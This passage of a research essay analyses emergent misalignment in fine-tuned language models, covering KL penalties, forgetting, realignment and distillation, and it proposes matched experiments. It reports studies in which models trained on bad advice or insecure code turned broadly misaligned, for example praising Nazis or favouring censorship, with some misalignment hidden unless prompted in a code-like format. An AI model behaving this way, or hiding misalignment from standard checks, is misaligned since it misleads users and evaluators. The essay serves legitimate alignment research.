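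*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL on an old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. It also argues that restraining a model on a new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. Whether training-domain KL predicts damage elsewhere is therefore an empirical question.

### From weights to outputs

For small weight changes, there is a simple formula for KL. If fine-tuning changes the weights θ by a small amount δ, then

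$$D(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,$$

where *F* is the Fisher information. This matrix is the average, over the model's own answers, of the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by its own transpose. The formula follows from the fact that KL is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative. Its slope at that point must therefore be zero, which leaves the squared term as the first one that matters. Reverse KL has the same approximation.

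So KL is roughly half the squared parameter change, with each direction weighted by how strongly it affects the outputs. Moving a weight by 0.1 produces a KL of 0.02 nats if its Fisher information is 4, but 0.0002 nats if its Fisher information is 0.04. The KL differs by a factor of 100 even though the parameter change has the same norm.

*F* also depends on the prompts. In the two-weight model described earlier, *u* affects the answers to all questions, while *v* affects only answers about car repair, so *v* has no Fisher information for prompts about other subjects. The exact forward KL for three updates of equal size is as follows:

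| Update | Distance moved | KL on car repair | KL elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* rises by 1 (broadly worse) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| *v* rises by 1 (worse on car repair) | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| *u* falls by 1 (broadly better) | 1 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

The bad update in *u* has 24 times the KL of the good one, although they are equal steps in opposite directions. The Fisher formula gives 0.083 nats for both because it treats the two directions alike and is accurate only for small steps. The true figures differ because the starting model already behaved well. An improvement would have to lower *u* to about −20 to reach a forward KL of 0.65, and nobody reading the answers would notice the change.

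Real networks show the same limits. In a small image-recognition experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, a Fisher-weighted norm explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for a plain sum of absolute weight changes and 96% for forward KL. Averaging the Fisher information over all directions would not help much. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) points out that averaging would be right if fine-tuning moved the weights at random, but the damage to safety varies with the task in ways that random changes would not produce.

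### Does KL predict forgetting?

The case for KL as a general predictor comes mainly from *RL's Razor*, a study of forgetting by Shenfeld and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning taught the new tasks with almost no loss of old skills, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only by degrading them. Forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting under both methods, and a curve fitted to it explained 71% of the variation.

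The image-recognition experiment allowed a stricter test. A small network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so there were many ways to be fully correct. The researchers computed which correct set of answers was closest to the network's existing predictions and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the answers it leads the model toward, and supervised training can have the same advantage with the right data. The researchers did not repeat this test with a language model, where the closest correct answers would be much harder to compute.

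Their theory explains why the starting probabilities matter. The smallest change that makes a model always correct is to drop its wrong answers and keep the relative probabilities of the right ones. The reverse KL of that change is

$$-\log p(\text{correct}),$$

where *p*(correct) is the probability that the starting model was already correct. The same formula applies to any behavior, including bad advice. If a model already gives sound advice 95% of the time, making it do so always requires a KL of at least 0.05 nats. If it gives dangerous advice 1% of the time, making it always do that requires at least 4.6. This is a more exact version of the argument from surprise, with output change in place of parameter change. But it is only a lower limit, and it applies only to the training domain. Sound advice in an unfamiliar style could change the outputs much more than 0.05 nats.

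#### On-policy data as the rival explanation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models but explained it differently. After supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.4 percentage points on other tasks. After reinforcement learning, it lost nothing, even though it improved more on the puzzles (60.4 points against 25.5). Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, and so did replacing the algorithm with a simpler one. The researchers attributed the advantage mainly to on-policy data, which the model keeps generating as it learns.

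The two explanations are compatible, since a model that learns from its own current answers tends to stay close to its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that on-policy data was the deciding factor, and they think it helps because it keeps KL low. Chen and colleagues tested that explanation and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. Their results for Llama-3.2-1B show why the correlation was not higher.

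| Training method | Instructions: points lost / KL | General knowledge: points lost / KL | Puzzles: points lost / KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers from a larger model | 26.2 / 61 | 28.9 / 48 | 24.2 / 1,255 |
| Supervised, the starting model's own correct answers | 6.9 / 52 | 34.6 / 39 | 25.3 / 797 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 / 2.6 | 0.3 / 4.1 | −0.6 / 71 |

Within each task, reinforcement learning has by far the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But on general knowledge and the puzzles, the supervised run with the lower KL forgot slightly more. KL tracks forgetting even less well between tasks. Reinforcement learning on the puzzles had a higher KL than supervised training on instructions (71 against 61), yet it did no harm. These figures are presumably totals for whole answers, so longer answers may explain part of this mismatch. Pooling tasks with such different scales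 would also weaken a correlation that holds within each one.

Surprise does not easily explain the middle row. The model wrote those answers itself, so they should have been among the least surprising correct answers available, but training on them still did serious damage in two of the three tasks. Generating new answers at the start of each pass largely solved the problem. A fixed set of answers becomes less typical of the model as training continues, and pre-update loss cannot measure that change.

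Other tests of the law have given mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset and an often negative one on another, with only six runs per setting. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link when models were trained by trying random weight changes, but none under reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it preserves more of the model's internal circuits. KL on the new task therefore seems to be a useful predictor of forgetting, but the relationship is too inconsistent to call a law.

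### From lost skills to values

A rule about forgetting may not apply to changes in values. Forgetting how to solve equations can only make a model worse, while its values can change for better or worse. Emergent misalignment is also more than a loss of good behavior, since the model starts to do new and coherent things such as praising Nazis.

It does seem to apply to the loss of safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats that loss as forgetting and adapts standard remedies to prevent it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) plots safety scores against KL as models train on harmless instructions. The scores fell as KL rose, but fell less in models whose earlier safety training had prepared them for later changes. The same KL can therefore accompany different drops in safety, depending on the starting model.

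The broadest recent test on alignment is in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They trained four chat models on mathematics and programming and tested 15 aspects of alignment, including truthfulness, sycophancy and the desire for power. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.5. We would expect this pattern from the work on forgetting. But supervised fine-tuning improved scores about as often as it worsened them, with 28 of 60 better and 30 worse.

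The researchers then added a penalty on KL from the starting model in two of the models. As they strengthened it, the average shift fell from 4.7 points to 2.3, and both improvements and damage shrank. This is good evidence that limiting output change limits changes in values, whether good or bad. But the training data had no moral content, so the study does not show how a bad dataset compares with a good one at the same KL.

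*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found shifts in both directions across 213 fine-tuned versions of two models. In many categories the average shift was toward misalignment, which fits the suggestion that any fine-tuning weakens a model's good character.

But that effect can't explain much of emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues also trained their model on good answers in each of their four domains. After that training, at most 1.3% of its replies to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4% to 26% after training on bad answers. The good runs may have changed the outputs less, but the researchers did not report the KL for either kind of run. Those figures would have helped to settle whether the bad runs were worse because they changed the model more.

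On-policy data does not protect values the way it protects skills. Askin and colleagues had a well-behaved Llama-3.1-8B model write its own answers to harmless prompts. A misaligned copy scored each token, and training moved the first model toward the tokens the copy favored. The trained model's misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 67.2%, compared with 57.6% after ordinary supervised training on the copy's harmless-looking answers. In similar runs with another model, removing any misaligned answers before each update made no difference. On-policy training keeps a model close to its starting point if there is a good solution nearby, but here the goal was to match a misaligned model, and training on its own answers brought the first model most of the way to matching it.

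The same kind of training also works with a good teacher. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) trained models to behave safely using their own answers, scored by a copy of the model that had been given safety instructions. These models balanced safety and reasoning ability better than models trained on fixed answers. So on-policy training can preserve existing skills, but whether it improves or corrupts a model's values depends on what it rewards.

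### Penalizing change during harmful training

If broad misalignment requires a large change in outputs, a KL penalty should prevent it. Its effect depends on where researchers apply it.

Soligo and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice while using KL divergence to penalize any change in its answers to similar questions on other subjects. Without the penalty, training on this advice had produced misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The training answers were the same and just as surprising at the start, so their surprise alone does not determine how far the bad behavior spreads.

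But when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training the narrow model on the same advice, it became broadly misaligned. This fits their finding that the broad solution reaches a lower loss with a smaller parameter change. Some models trained with weaker penalties looked narrow, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight changes.

The broadly misaligned models also had about twice the KL divergence of the narrow ones, even on medical questions. Broad misalignment is thus a smaller change in weights than narrow misalignment but a larger change in outputs, so parameter change and KL can't both measure how far a model has "really" moved.

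This may explain why Kaczér and colleagues could reduce broad misalignment with a penalty computed only on the training data. They added the KL divergence to the loss, multiplied by a penalty strength λ. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training on insecure code and on bad medical advice.

| Penalty strength λ | Code: general questions | Code: same domain | Medical: general questions | Medical: same domain |
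|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

A weak KL penalty reduced broad misalignment while the model still learned the bad task. At λ = 0.03, the rate of misaligned answers to general questions fell by almost 90% for code and by about half for medical advice, while the rates in the training domain hardly changed. At λ = 0.1 and above, the model also learned much less of the bad behavior. The medical result overstates the improvement a little, because the penalty also made the model more coherent. Among its coherent medical answers, the misaligned share seems to have fallen from about 76% to 66%. Each figure comes from a single run.

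The penalty also kept the model from learning some harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic exercise in which the symbols change meaning, so that "+" might mean "multiply". Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of it, while fine-tuning with the penalty (λ = 0.1) reached 0% to 1%. On the version with normal symbols, the penalized model did better than the one trained without the penalty (48% against 37%). A model that has always treated "+" as addition gives the new meaning about as low a probability as it gives dangerous advice, so the penalty hinders learning either one.

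The model could still learn some new things under the penalty. Before training, it answered none of a set of Faroese reading questions correctly. After training, it answered 44.6% correctly with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The answers were passages copied from the text, so the model may mostly have had to learn the answer format. In reinforcement learning on math problems, a penalty of the same strength lowered accuracy by only about three points.

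A KL penalty would presumably limit emergent alignment too, since it opposes any departure from the starting model and shrank the improvements Elcock and colleagues found. I found no published test of this on narrow good data. Such a test would be most informative with a badly behaved starting model, because good answers, rather than bad ones, would then require a large change.

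## Changing the starting model

Most comparisons of good and bad narrow training start with a well-behaved model, which finds good answers familiar and bad ones surprising. For a misaligned starting model, good answers should be surprising and bad ones familiar. If surprise causes the effects of narrow training to spread, narrow good training should improve this model's behavior broadly, and further bad training should change it little.

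The two-weight model illustrates how large the difference could be. At the start, it gives bad answers on car repair 0.7% of the time, and a good answer produces a gradient of about 0.007 on the log-odds. Once bad training has raised the rate to 50%, the same good answer produces a gradient of 0.5, which is 75 times as large. The gradient shrinks again as the model recovers. The argument from surprise therefore predicts a fast, broad improvement that levels off near the original behavior.

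### Recovery from narrow bad training

Realignment means fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples to restore its behavior, and it seems to take very little data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then trained it on harmless examples. After 200 of these, the model no longer showed misalignment in their tests. They also report that the harmless data can be unrelated to alignment.

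Tennant, Timm and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, tried a less obvious remedy. They made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misaligned with dangerous medical advice, then trained it on 1,600 questions and answers based on optimistic essays about the future of AI. Misalignment on the eight standard questions fell to about its original level. So did the rate of false answers to simple factual questions, although the essays were not about trivia. (Before this second stage, the model had claimed that Mickey Mouse wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.)

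A commenter on the post objected that the experiment had no control with unrelated text. The model may have forgotten the bad medical advice without learning anything good from the essays. Wang and colleagues' result with unrelated data strengthens this objection. If almost any ordinary data restores a model, realignment is poor evidence that *good* conduct spreads.

Askin and colleagues ran the most systematic test. They combined three domains with four tasks to form 12 cells, and wrote a good and a bad answer to every prompt. They trained a separate copy of each of three chat models on the bad answers from each cell. They then trained every misaligned copy on the good answers from each of the 12 cells in turn, with the same settings and number of examples (4,100). Most of these runs brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects, whichever cell had caused it. For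 example, good medical summaries could repair a model that had learned bad financial advice.

Bad training had spread much less evenly, mostly to prompts that shared its task. Good training therefore seems to spread at least as widely from a misaligned start as bad training does from a good start. The argument from surprise predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with the view that bad data inherently spreads further.

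The measure probably makes the good runs look better than they were, though. With the usual cutoff of 30, an answer that improves from 25 to 35 no longer counts as misaligned. When nearly every run ends with a rate close to zero, we cannot tell from the rate which good data worked best. Askin and colleagues did not report the loss on the good answers before realignment, so the assumption that those answers were surprising remains untested.

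### Answer length and hidden misalignment

Rao and colleagues doubt that realignment is as quick or as lasting as it looks. When they fine-tuned a model on risky, then safe, then risky financial advice, misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples. More strangely, the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

The safe answers had been much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched them to the length of the risky answers, the immunity disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. It is less clear whether the quick recovery disappeared too. In their abstract, they write that it largely did, but in their results they describe the model realigning soon after the switch to safe data, even with matched lengths. The safest reading is that length explains the immunity and perhaps some of the speed, but not the whole recovery. The researchers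 used only one model and eight test questions. Askin and colleagues' results come from many more runs, although those might also contain length differences.

The smaller gradients in the safe phase, mentioned earlier, seem to conflict with the idea that good answers surprise a misaligned model. But the gradients also spiked each time the data changed, including at the switch to safe answers. We would expect this pattern if the safe answers were surprising at first and the model then learned them quickly.

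Standard questions can also miss misalignment that remains after further fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary, helpful chat answers. Its misalignment rate on the eight standard questions fell to about 0.1%. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, the rate was still very small, at 0.41%, but the original model's was 0%.

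The two-weight model shows why some misalignment might remain. Training on bad car repair advice raises both weights to 0.5. Training on good answers about other subjects can lower only *u*, the weight that affects all questions. When *u* is back at 0, the model gives bad answers on other subjects 0.7% of the time, as it did originally. On car repair it still gives them 7.6% of the time, because nothing has lowered *v*.

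Mixing good and bad data in a single run hides far more misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat answers, GPT-4o's misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the Python format, it was 25%. GPT-4.1's misalignment was at most 2.1% on the standard questions and 43.3% with the Python format.

GPT-4.1 had written the chat answers itself, so before training they should have surprised it about as little as any data could. Going by their pre-update loss, they should have had little effect on the model, yet they almost entirely prevented misalignment in ordinary conversation. They probably became surprising as soon as the insecure code began to change the model, and training on them then counteracted that change. If so, researchers need to measure the loss on good data throughout training, as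 well as at the start, to learn how much that data matters.

### Teachers and students

Askin and colleagues also compared the two directions using distillation, which controls for more factors. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the token probabilities of a "teacher". They paired misaligned teachers with well-behaved students, and well-behaved teachers with misaligned students.

The misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 52.1% of the teachers' answers were misaligned on average. The rate for their students was 39.9% when trained to match the teachers' full probabilities and 29.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' answers. The well-behaved teachers removed almost all of their students' misalignment. On a smaller set of tests, the Llama students' average misalignment rate fell from 75.3% to 0.4%.

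The two directions used the same kinds of model, with teacher and student swapped. The well-behaved model was always the original chat model, and the misaligned one was the same model plus a LoRA update, so the distance between their weights was the same in both directions. In principle, the student could also match its teacher exactly in both, by learning the bad update in one and canceling it in the other. So neither the distance to the target nor the capacity of the update explains why the good direction worked better.

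Askin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models had been through extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them, which may have made good behavior easier to restore than to remove. The distillation prompts may also have conveyed good behavior better than bad. Uneven filtering could be a third reason, but it can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had a judge remove the misaligned teachers' worst answers before training but did not filter the good teachers' answers. However, transfer was also incomplete when the students generated the training answers themselves, and filtering those answers had almost no effect.

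Surprise might also explain the gap. The bad teachers' filtered answers looked harmless, so they were probably not very surprising to a well-behaved student, while a good teacher's answers may have been very surprising to a misaligned one. The KL divergence between teacher and student at the start of each run would help test this, but the researchers did not report it.

In one variation, the researchers took 800 of the bad answers that had misaligned a student and trained the student to match a well-behaved teacher's token probabilities on them. The student had already learned these answers, so the text itself should have been unsurprising, and we would have expected almost no effect based on its raw loss. But the teacher's probabilities were very different from the student's, and matching them cut misalignment from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen3-14B. So the kind of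 surprise that matters is how far the student is from its *target*. In ordinary fine-tuning, that distance is the excess loss.

### Erosion and elasticity

A model that became misaligned through brief fine-tuning is still mostly a safety-trained model. Its safety training may have involved hundreds of thousands of examples, and the bad fine-tuning only a few thousand. Good examples may therefore return it to a nearby earlier state, whereas bad training moves a safe model toward behavior its developers had trained it to avoid. Two accounts of misalignment develop this idea but differ on which state the model returns to.

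Giordani argues that emergent misalignment is the erosion of safety training. On this view, fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the changes that post-training made, rather than teaching the model anything new about being evil, so the base model's behavior reappears.

He also compared the activations of the base, chat and misaligned models layer by layer. He took the average difference between the chat model and the base model as the "alignment direction" and measured how far along it the misaligned model lay. The misaligned model was close to the chat model in the early layers but drifted toward the base model in the deeper ones. He found that one of the main directions in which post-training had changed the model's response to insecure code closely matched the main direction for toxic conversation. If the same internal mechanism suppresses both insecure code and toxic conversation, weakening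 it by training on insecure code would affect conversation too.

This could explain why the effect is broad, but Giordani computed the alignment direction from insecure code, the same data used to train the misaligned model. Some of the drift may therefore reflect the coding task rather than a general loss of alignment.

The elasticity account comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2025). *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) summarizes it as the claim that models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining. The intuition is that pretraining accounts for most of the data and computing that go into a model, so its influence should be hard to overwrite. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that larger models, and models pretrained on more data, revert more strongly.

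The accounts make different predictions about changes to the starting model:

| Account | Good training, misaligned model | Harmless training, safe model | Bad training, model without safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Broad improvement that levels off | Little change if the answers are familiar | Less spread, if bad answers are less surprising |
| Erosion | Rebuilds what bad training weakened | Some loss of safety if it affects shared mechanisms | Little change, because there is little to erode |
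| Elasticity | Slow or temporary, because it works against pretraining | Drift back toward pretraining | Little change |

Quick realignment is evidence against elasticity, at least in this simple form. If models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, good data has to overcome that tendency, and a few hundred examples should not be enough. A defender could reply that the bad fine-tuning was too brief to undo the safety training, but then the return to good behavior has little to do with pretraining.

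Tice and colleagues also tested the prediction about harmless training. They trained their safety-trained models further on about 1.9 million harmless conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models stayed about as aligned as they were after safety training and did not drift back toward their pretrained behavior. However, they were small, with 6.9 billion weights, so a pull toward pretrained behavior that grows with size might still appear in larger models.

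A result from Wang and colleagues bears on the last column. They fine-tuned a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had never had safety training, on incorrect advice. Before this fine-tuning, 7% of its answers to their test questions counted as misaligned, mostly in a few narrow areas. The fine-tuning made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the safety-trained version, which is hard to explain if the cause is eroded safety training. Giordani could answer that the helpful-only model still had other post-training to lose, since its developers had taught it to be a useful assistant.

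The same reply defends the surprise explanation. A helpful-only model is more likely to answer dangerous requests, but it isn't obviously more likely to give wrong advice about brakes in reply to an innocent question. The bad answers may have been just as surprising to it as to the safety-trained model, and if so, we should expect equal spread.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, the helpful-only version became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained one. A model can only be rewarded for answers it produces, so an initial tendency to misbehave probably makes this training more effective. Familiarity with bad behavior seems to have increased the spread here, the opposite of what we would expect if surprise alone explained it.

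### Changing the pretraining data

Tice and colleagues intervened earlier than safety training, by changing the text about AI in the pretraining data. They pretrained four versions of the same model on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary web text, and another used the same text without most documents that mention AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents (about 1% of the data), such as news stories and textbook chapters, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI always chooses well in one version's documents and always badly in the other's.

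They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in only one of the two sets of questions.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
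| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

In this experiment, the good data had a much larger effect than the bad data. Adding good stories lowered misalignment by 36 points on the covered scenarios, while adding a similar number of bad stories raised it by only 6. On the other scenarios, good stories lowered misalignment by 34 points and bad stories had no effect. Headroom cannot explain this difference, because the model trained on ordinary text had slightly more room to get worse than to improve.

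Surprise is a plausible explanation. Ordinary web text already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so adding more would have taught the model little. Stories about an AI that carefully does the right thing were probably rarer. The lower misalignment rates after filtering fit this explanation, since they suggest that ordinary text had already made the model expect bad behavior from AI. But Tice and colleagues did not report the loss on the two kinds of story, and they pretrained each version only once. The result also depends on timing, as bad stories raised misalignment more when the researchers added them near the end of pretraining. Training on stories about AI is also quite different from fine-tuning on bad answers, so this is only a loose counterpart to emergent alignment.

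#### Why all four models still became misaligned

After pretraining, all four models went through the same post-training, including safety training. The differences shrank but did not disappear. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with good stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

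Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and no kind of pretraining was consistently better than the others. For example, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model pretrained on stories of well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

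This result would count against the argument from surprise only if the models' different expectations of AI had given them different losses on the bad advice. The researchers did not measure those losses, but there is good reason to think they were about the same in all four models. The stories were about an AI facing shutdown or an opportunity to deceive its developers, which has little to do with how an assistant answers a question about headaches. All four models learned to answer such questions from the same post-training data.

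A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each model behaves like a mixture of a decent and a malicious character, and that the malicious one's share is 34% in the model trained on ordinary text and 9% in the one with good stories. A bad answer can be at most 3.8 times as probable under the first model as under the second, a difference of 1.3 nats. For a 100-token answer, that is 0.013 nats per token, which is negligible. If surprise determines the spread, all four models should have become about equally misaligned.

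The same calculation shows why starting with a better character may offer little protection. The odds that the character is malicious differ about fivefold between the two models. A single bad answer that is five times as likely to come from the malicious character would cancel this difference, and the datasets contain thousands of such answers. The result is therefore also compatible with Evans's account of why bad training spreads. It mainly shows that changing a model's expectations about AI in general does not protect it from narrow bad training.

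### A more neutral start

A better starting point would be a model that is equally inclined to behave well or badly and has no recent good or bad state to return to. If it gives a good and a bad answer to the same question a probability of 0.5 each, both answers have a loss of 0.69 nats and equally large gradients with respect to the log-odds. The model also has as much room to improve as to get worse. Surprise, room to change and a return to earlier training would then favor neither direction. If bad training still spread further, the cause would have to be something else about bad behavior.

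None of the models above quite fits. A misaligned copy of a safe model is still close to the safe model it was made from. The helpful-only Mistral model had no safety training to return to, but it was far from neutral because it already complied with almost every harmful request.

Tice and colleagues' pretrained models come closer. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the one trained with added bad stories chose it 51% of the time. Researchers could train copies of these models on good or bad choices in one kind of scenario and test them on other kinds. They would have to select scenarios in which the model is undecided, because a model could also average near 50% by being almost certain of the bad option in half the scenarios and of the good option in the rest.

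Askin and colleagues' artificial language allows an even simpler check. In one version, they pretrained the small model on equal numbers of examples of the two arbitrary rules, then trained it to follow the "aligned" rule everywhere before testing how the other one spread. If they skipped the middle step, they could train one copy of the pretrained model on each rule from the same starting point. Neither rule is good or bad, so in a fair test the two should spread about equally after accounting for differences in difficulty. A large gap would mean that the method itself favors one side, which would be useful to know before trying the same comparison with real advice.

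## What a matched comparison would have to look like

Before fine-tuning, a well-behaved model usually has higher loss on bad answers than on good ones, and training on bad answers probably also moves its weights further and changes its outputs more. In a matched comparison, researchers make a good run and a bad run equal on one of these quantities, then measure how much of the difference in spread remains.

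### What each match tests

If the effects of bad fine-tuning spread further only because the data is more surprising, then fine-tuning on good and bad answers matched on pre-update loss should have effects that spread equally far. The match should be on excess loss, which is the part of the loss that training can remove.

Researchers should compare the whole spread of token losses, because two datasets with the same average loss can have their surprise on different kinds of token. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies "confident conflicts", where the model is almost sure of one token and the training answer contains another. Leaving out tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both uncertainty and probability nearly eliminated forgetting.

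Parameter change and KL divergence are steps between surprise and spread, which statisticians call mediators. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* divides a total effect into an indirect part that runs through the mediator and a direct part that does not. Here the total effect is the gap in spread between ordinary good and bad runs. If the gap falls from 20 points to 8 when the runs have equal parameter change, the indirect part is 12 points. That would not show that surprise caused the difference in parameter change, because bad examples might move the weights further for another reason, such as having more consistent gradients.

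The subtraction is valid only under two conditions. First, an extra unit of parameter change must matter equally in good and bad runs. If it doesn't, the remaining gap depends on the size of change at which researchers match the runs. Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest this is a problem, since keeping more of a bad-advice update steadily raised misalignment, while keeping more of a good-advice update had little effect.

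Second, there must be no other factor that influences both the mediator and the outcome. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* notes that violating this condition can bias even a randomized trial. Suppose training on good answers in an odd layout moves the weights as far as training on dangerous advice does. The two runs then match on parameter change, but much of the change in the good run came from learning the layout, so the effect of training on good conduct looks weaker than it is.

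#### Two kinds of KL match

Equal KL on unrelated prompts comes close to equating the outcome itself. *TMS* (2026) proves that the KL on a set of prompts limits how much the average score on those prompts can change. For a score between 0 and 1, the standard inequality behind the proof gives

$$|\text{change in average score}|\le\sqrt{D/2},$$

where *D* is the average reverse KL per answer. (The published theorem states a limit twice as large.) If *D* is 0.02 nats, the rate of bad answers can change by at most 10 percentage points. Two runs with the same small KL on unrelated prompts must therefore both show little spread, whatever the reason for the original gap. The outcomes could still differ somewhat, because one run might change the model's conduct and the other only its wording.

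KL divergence on the training domain is a more useful quantity to match because it doesn't already include the spread to other domains. But the mixed results on forgetting suggest that it is only loosely related to how the model changes outside the training domain.

### Why one pair of runs rarely matches on everything

The data and the starting model determine the pre-update loss. Parameter change and KL also depend on the training, and adjusting one changes the other. Suppose a bad update has a norm of 2 and a KL of 0.40 nats, and a good update has a norm of 1 and a KL of 0.05. Doubling the good update makes the norms equal, but its KL rises only to about 0.20, because the KL of a small update grows roughly with the square of its size. Matching the KL would require multiplying the good update by about 2.8, which would make its norm about 40% larger than the bad update's.

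The mismatch comes from the directions of the updates, which may be what makes bad training different. Researchers could adjust the data and settings until all three quantities matched, but they might end up comparing two unusual runs.

A well-behaved starting model makes the problem worse. In the two-weight model, a good update had to be about 20 times as long as a bad one to reach the same forward KL. If the starting model were undecided, equal steps in opposite directions would also produce equal KL, so an undecided model offers the best chance of matching every quantity at once. With other models, matching one quantity at a time is more sensible, with a different pair of runs for each.

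### Matching the data

A good starting point for any of these comparisons is a pair of datasets that differ only in their answers, like those of Askin and colleagues. Researchers could then select or rewrite answers to make the losses equal.

Researchers could easily match the data by computing the starting model's loss on every answer, then keeping the more surprising good answers and the less surprising bad ones. But this also changes the content. The least surprising bad answers may be the mildest, and some of the most surprising good ones may be wrong.

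An experiment on pretraining shows how much selection by loss can matter. In *DataMan* (2025), a model trained on the lowest-perplexity documents predicted text from all seven test sources worse than one trained on a random sample. Its overall perplexity was 16.0, compared with 10.8 for the random sample and 11.3 for a model trained on the highest-perplexity documents. In a matched comparison, independent ratings of how harmful or helpful the selected answers are would at least show whether selecting by loss had changed their severity.

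Examples with equal loss can also have different training histories. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how much an OLMo-2-7B model forgot of 50,000 examples from its instruction training after it was fine-tuned on chemistry text. Only some of these examples had been familiar to the base model. Among examples with the same loss just before the chemistry training, the model forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the others. This result concerns old examples rather than new training data, but it suggests that the difference between suppressed and never-learned behavior could matter even when the losses are equal.

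Rewriting good answers in an unfamiliar style avoids selection but adds surprise unrelated to what the answers say. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that fitting a teacher's style can cause forgetting even when every answer is correct. The proof assumes that the teacher's style is stronger for one class of answers than for another, so any new style should at least be equally strong across the dataset. Researchers would also need to fine-tune a model on bad answers in the same style, because format alone can affect how far the training spreads, as it did when Li and colleagues moved bad advice into computer code.

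A third option is to add an instruction that makes bad answers more predictable, as in inoculation prompting. But such an instruction may also limit spread for reasons unrelated to predictability. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that, across four behaviors and two models, behavior spread less when the system prompt used in training was further from the model's default persona. An instruction to be malicious could therefore reduce both surprise and spread without the drop in surprise causing the drop in spread.

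### Matching the training runs

To match parameter change or KL, researchers can save checkpoints (copies of the model during training) and compare a good and a bad one that have moved equally far from the original model. But the two may be at very different stages of learning. The bad run might get there after 20 updates, when it has barely learned the task, and the good run after 300, when it has begun to memorize its data. A single number can be a poor guide to a model's state. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), models with the same pretraining loss performed differently on later tasks, depending on their size, the training algorithm and how long training continued after the loss had leveled off.

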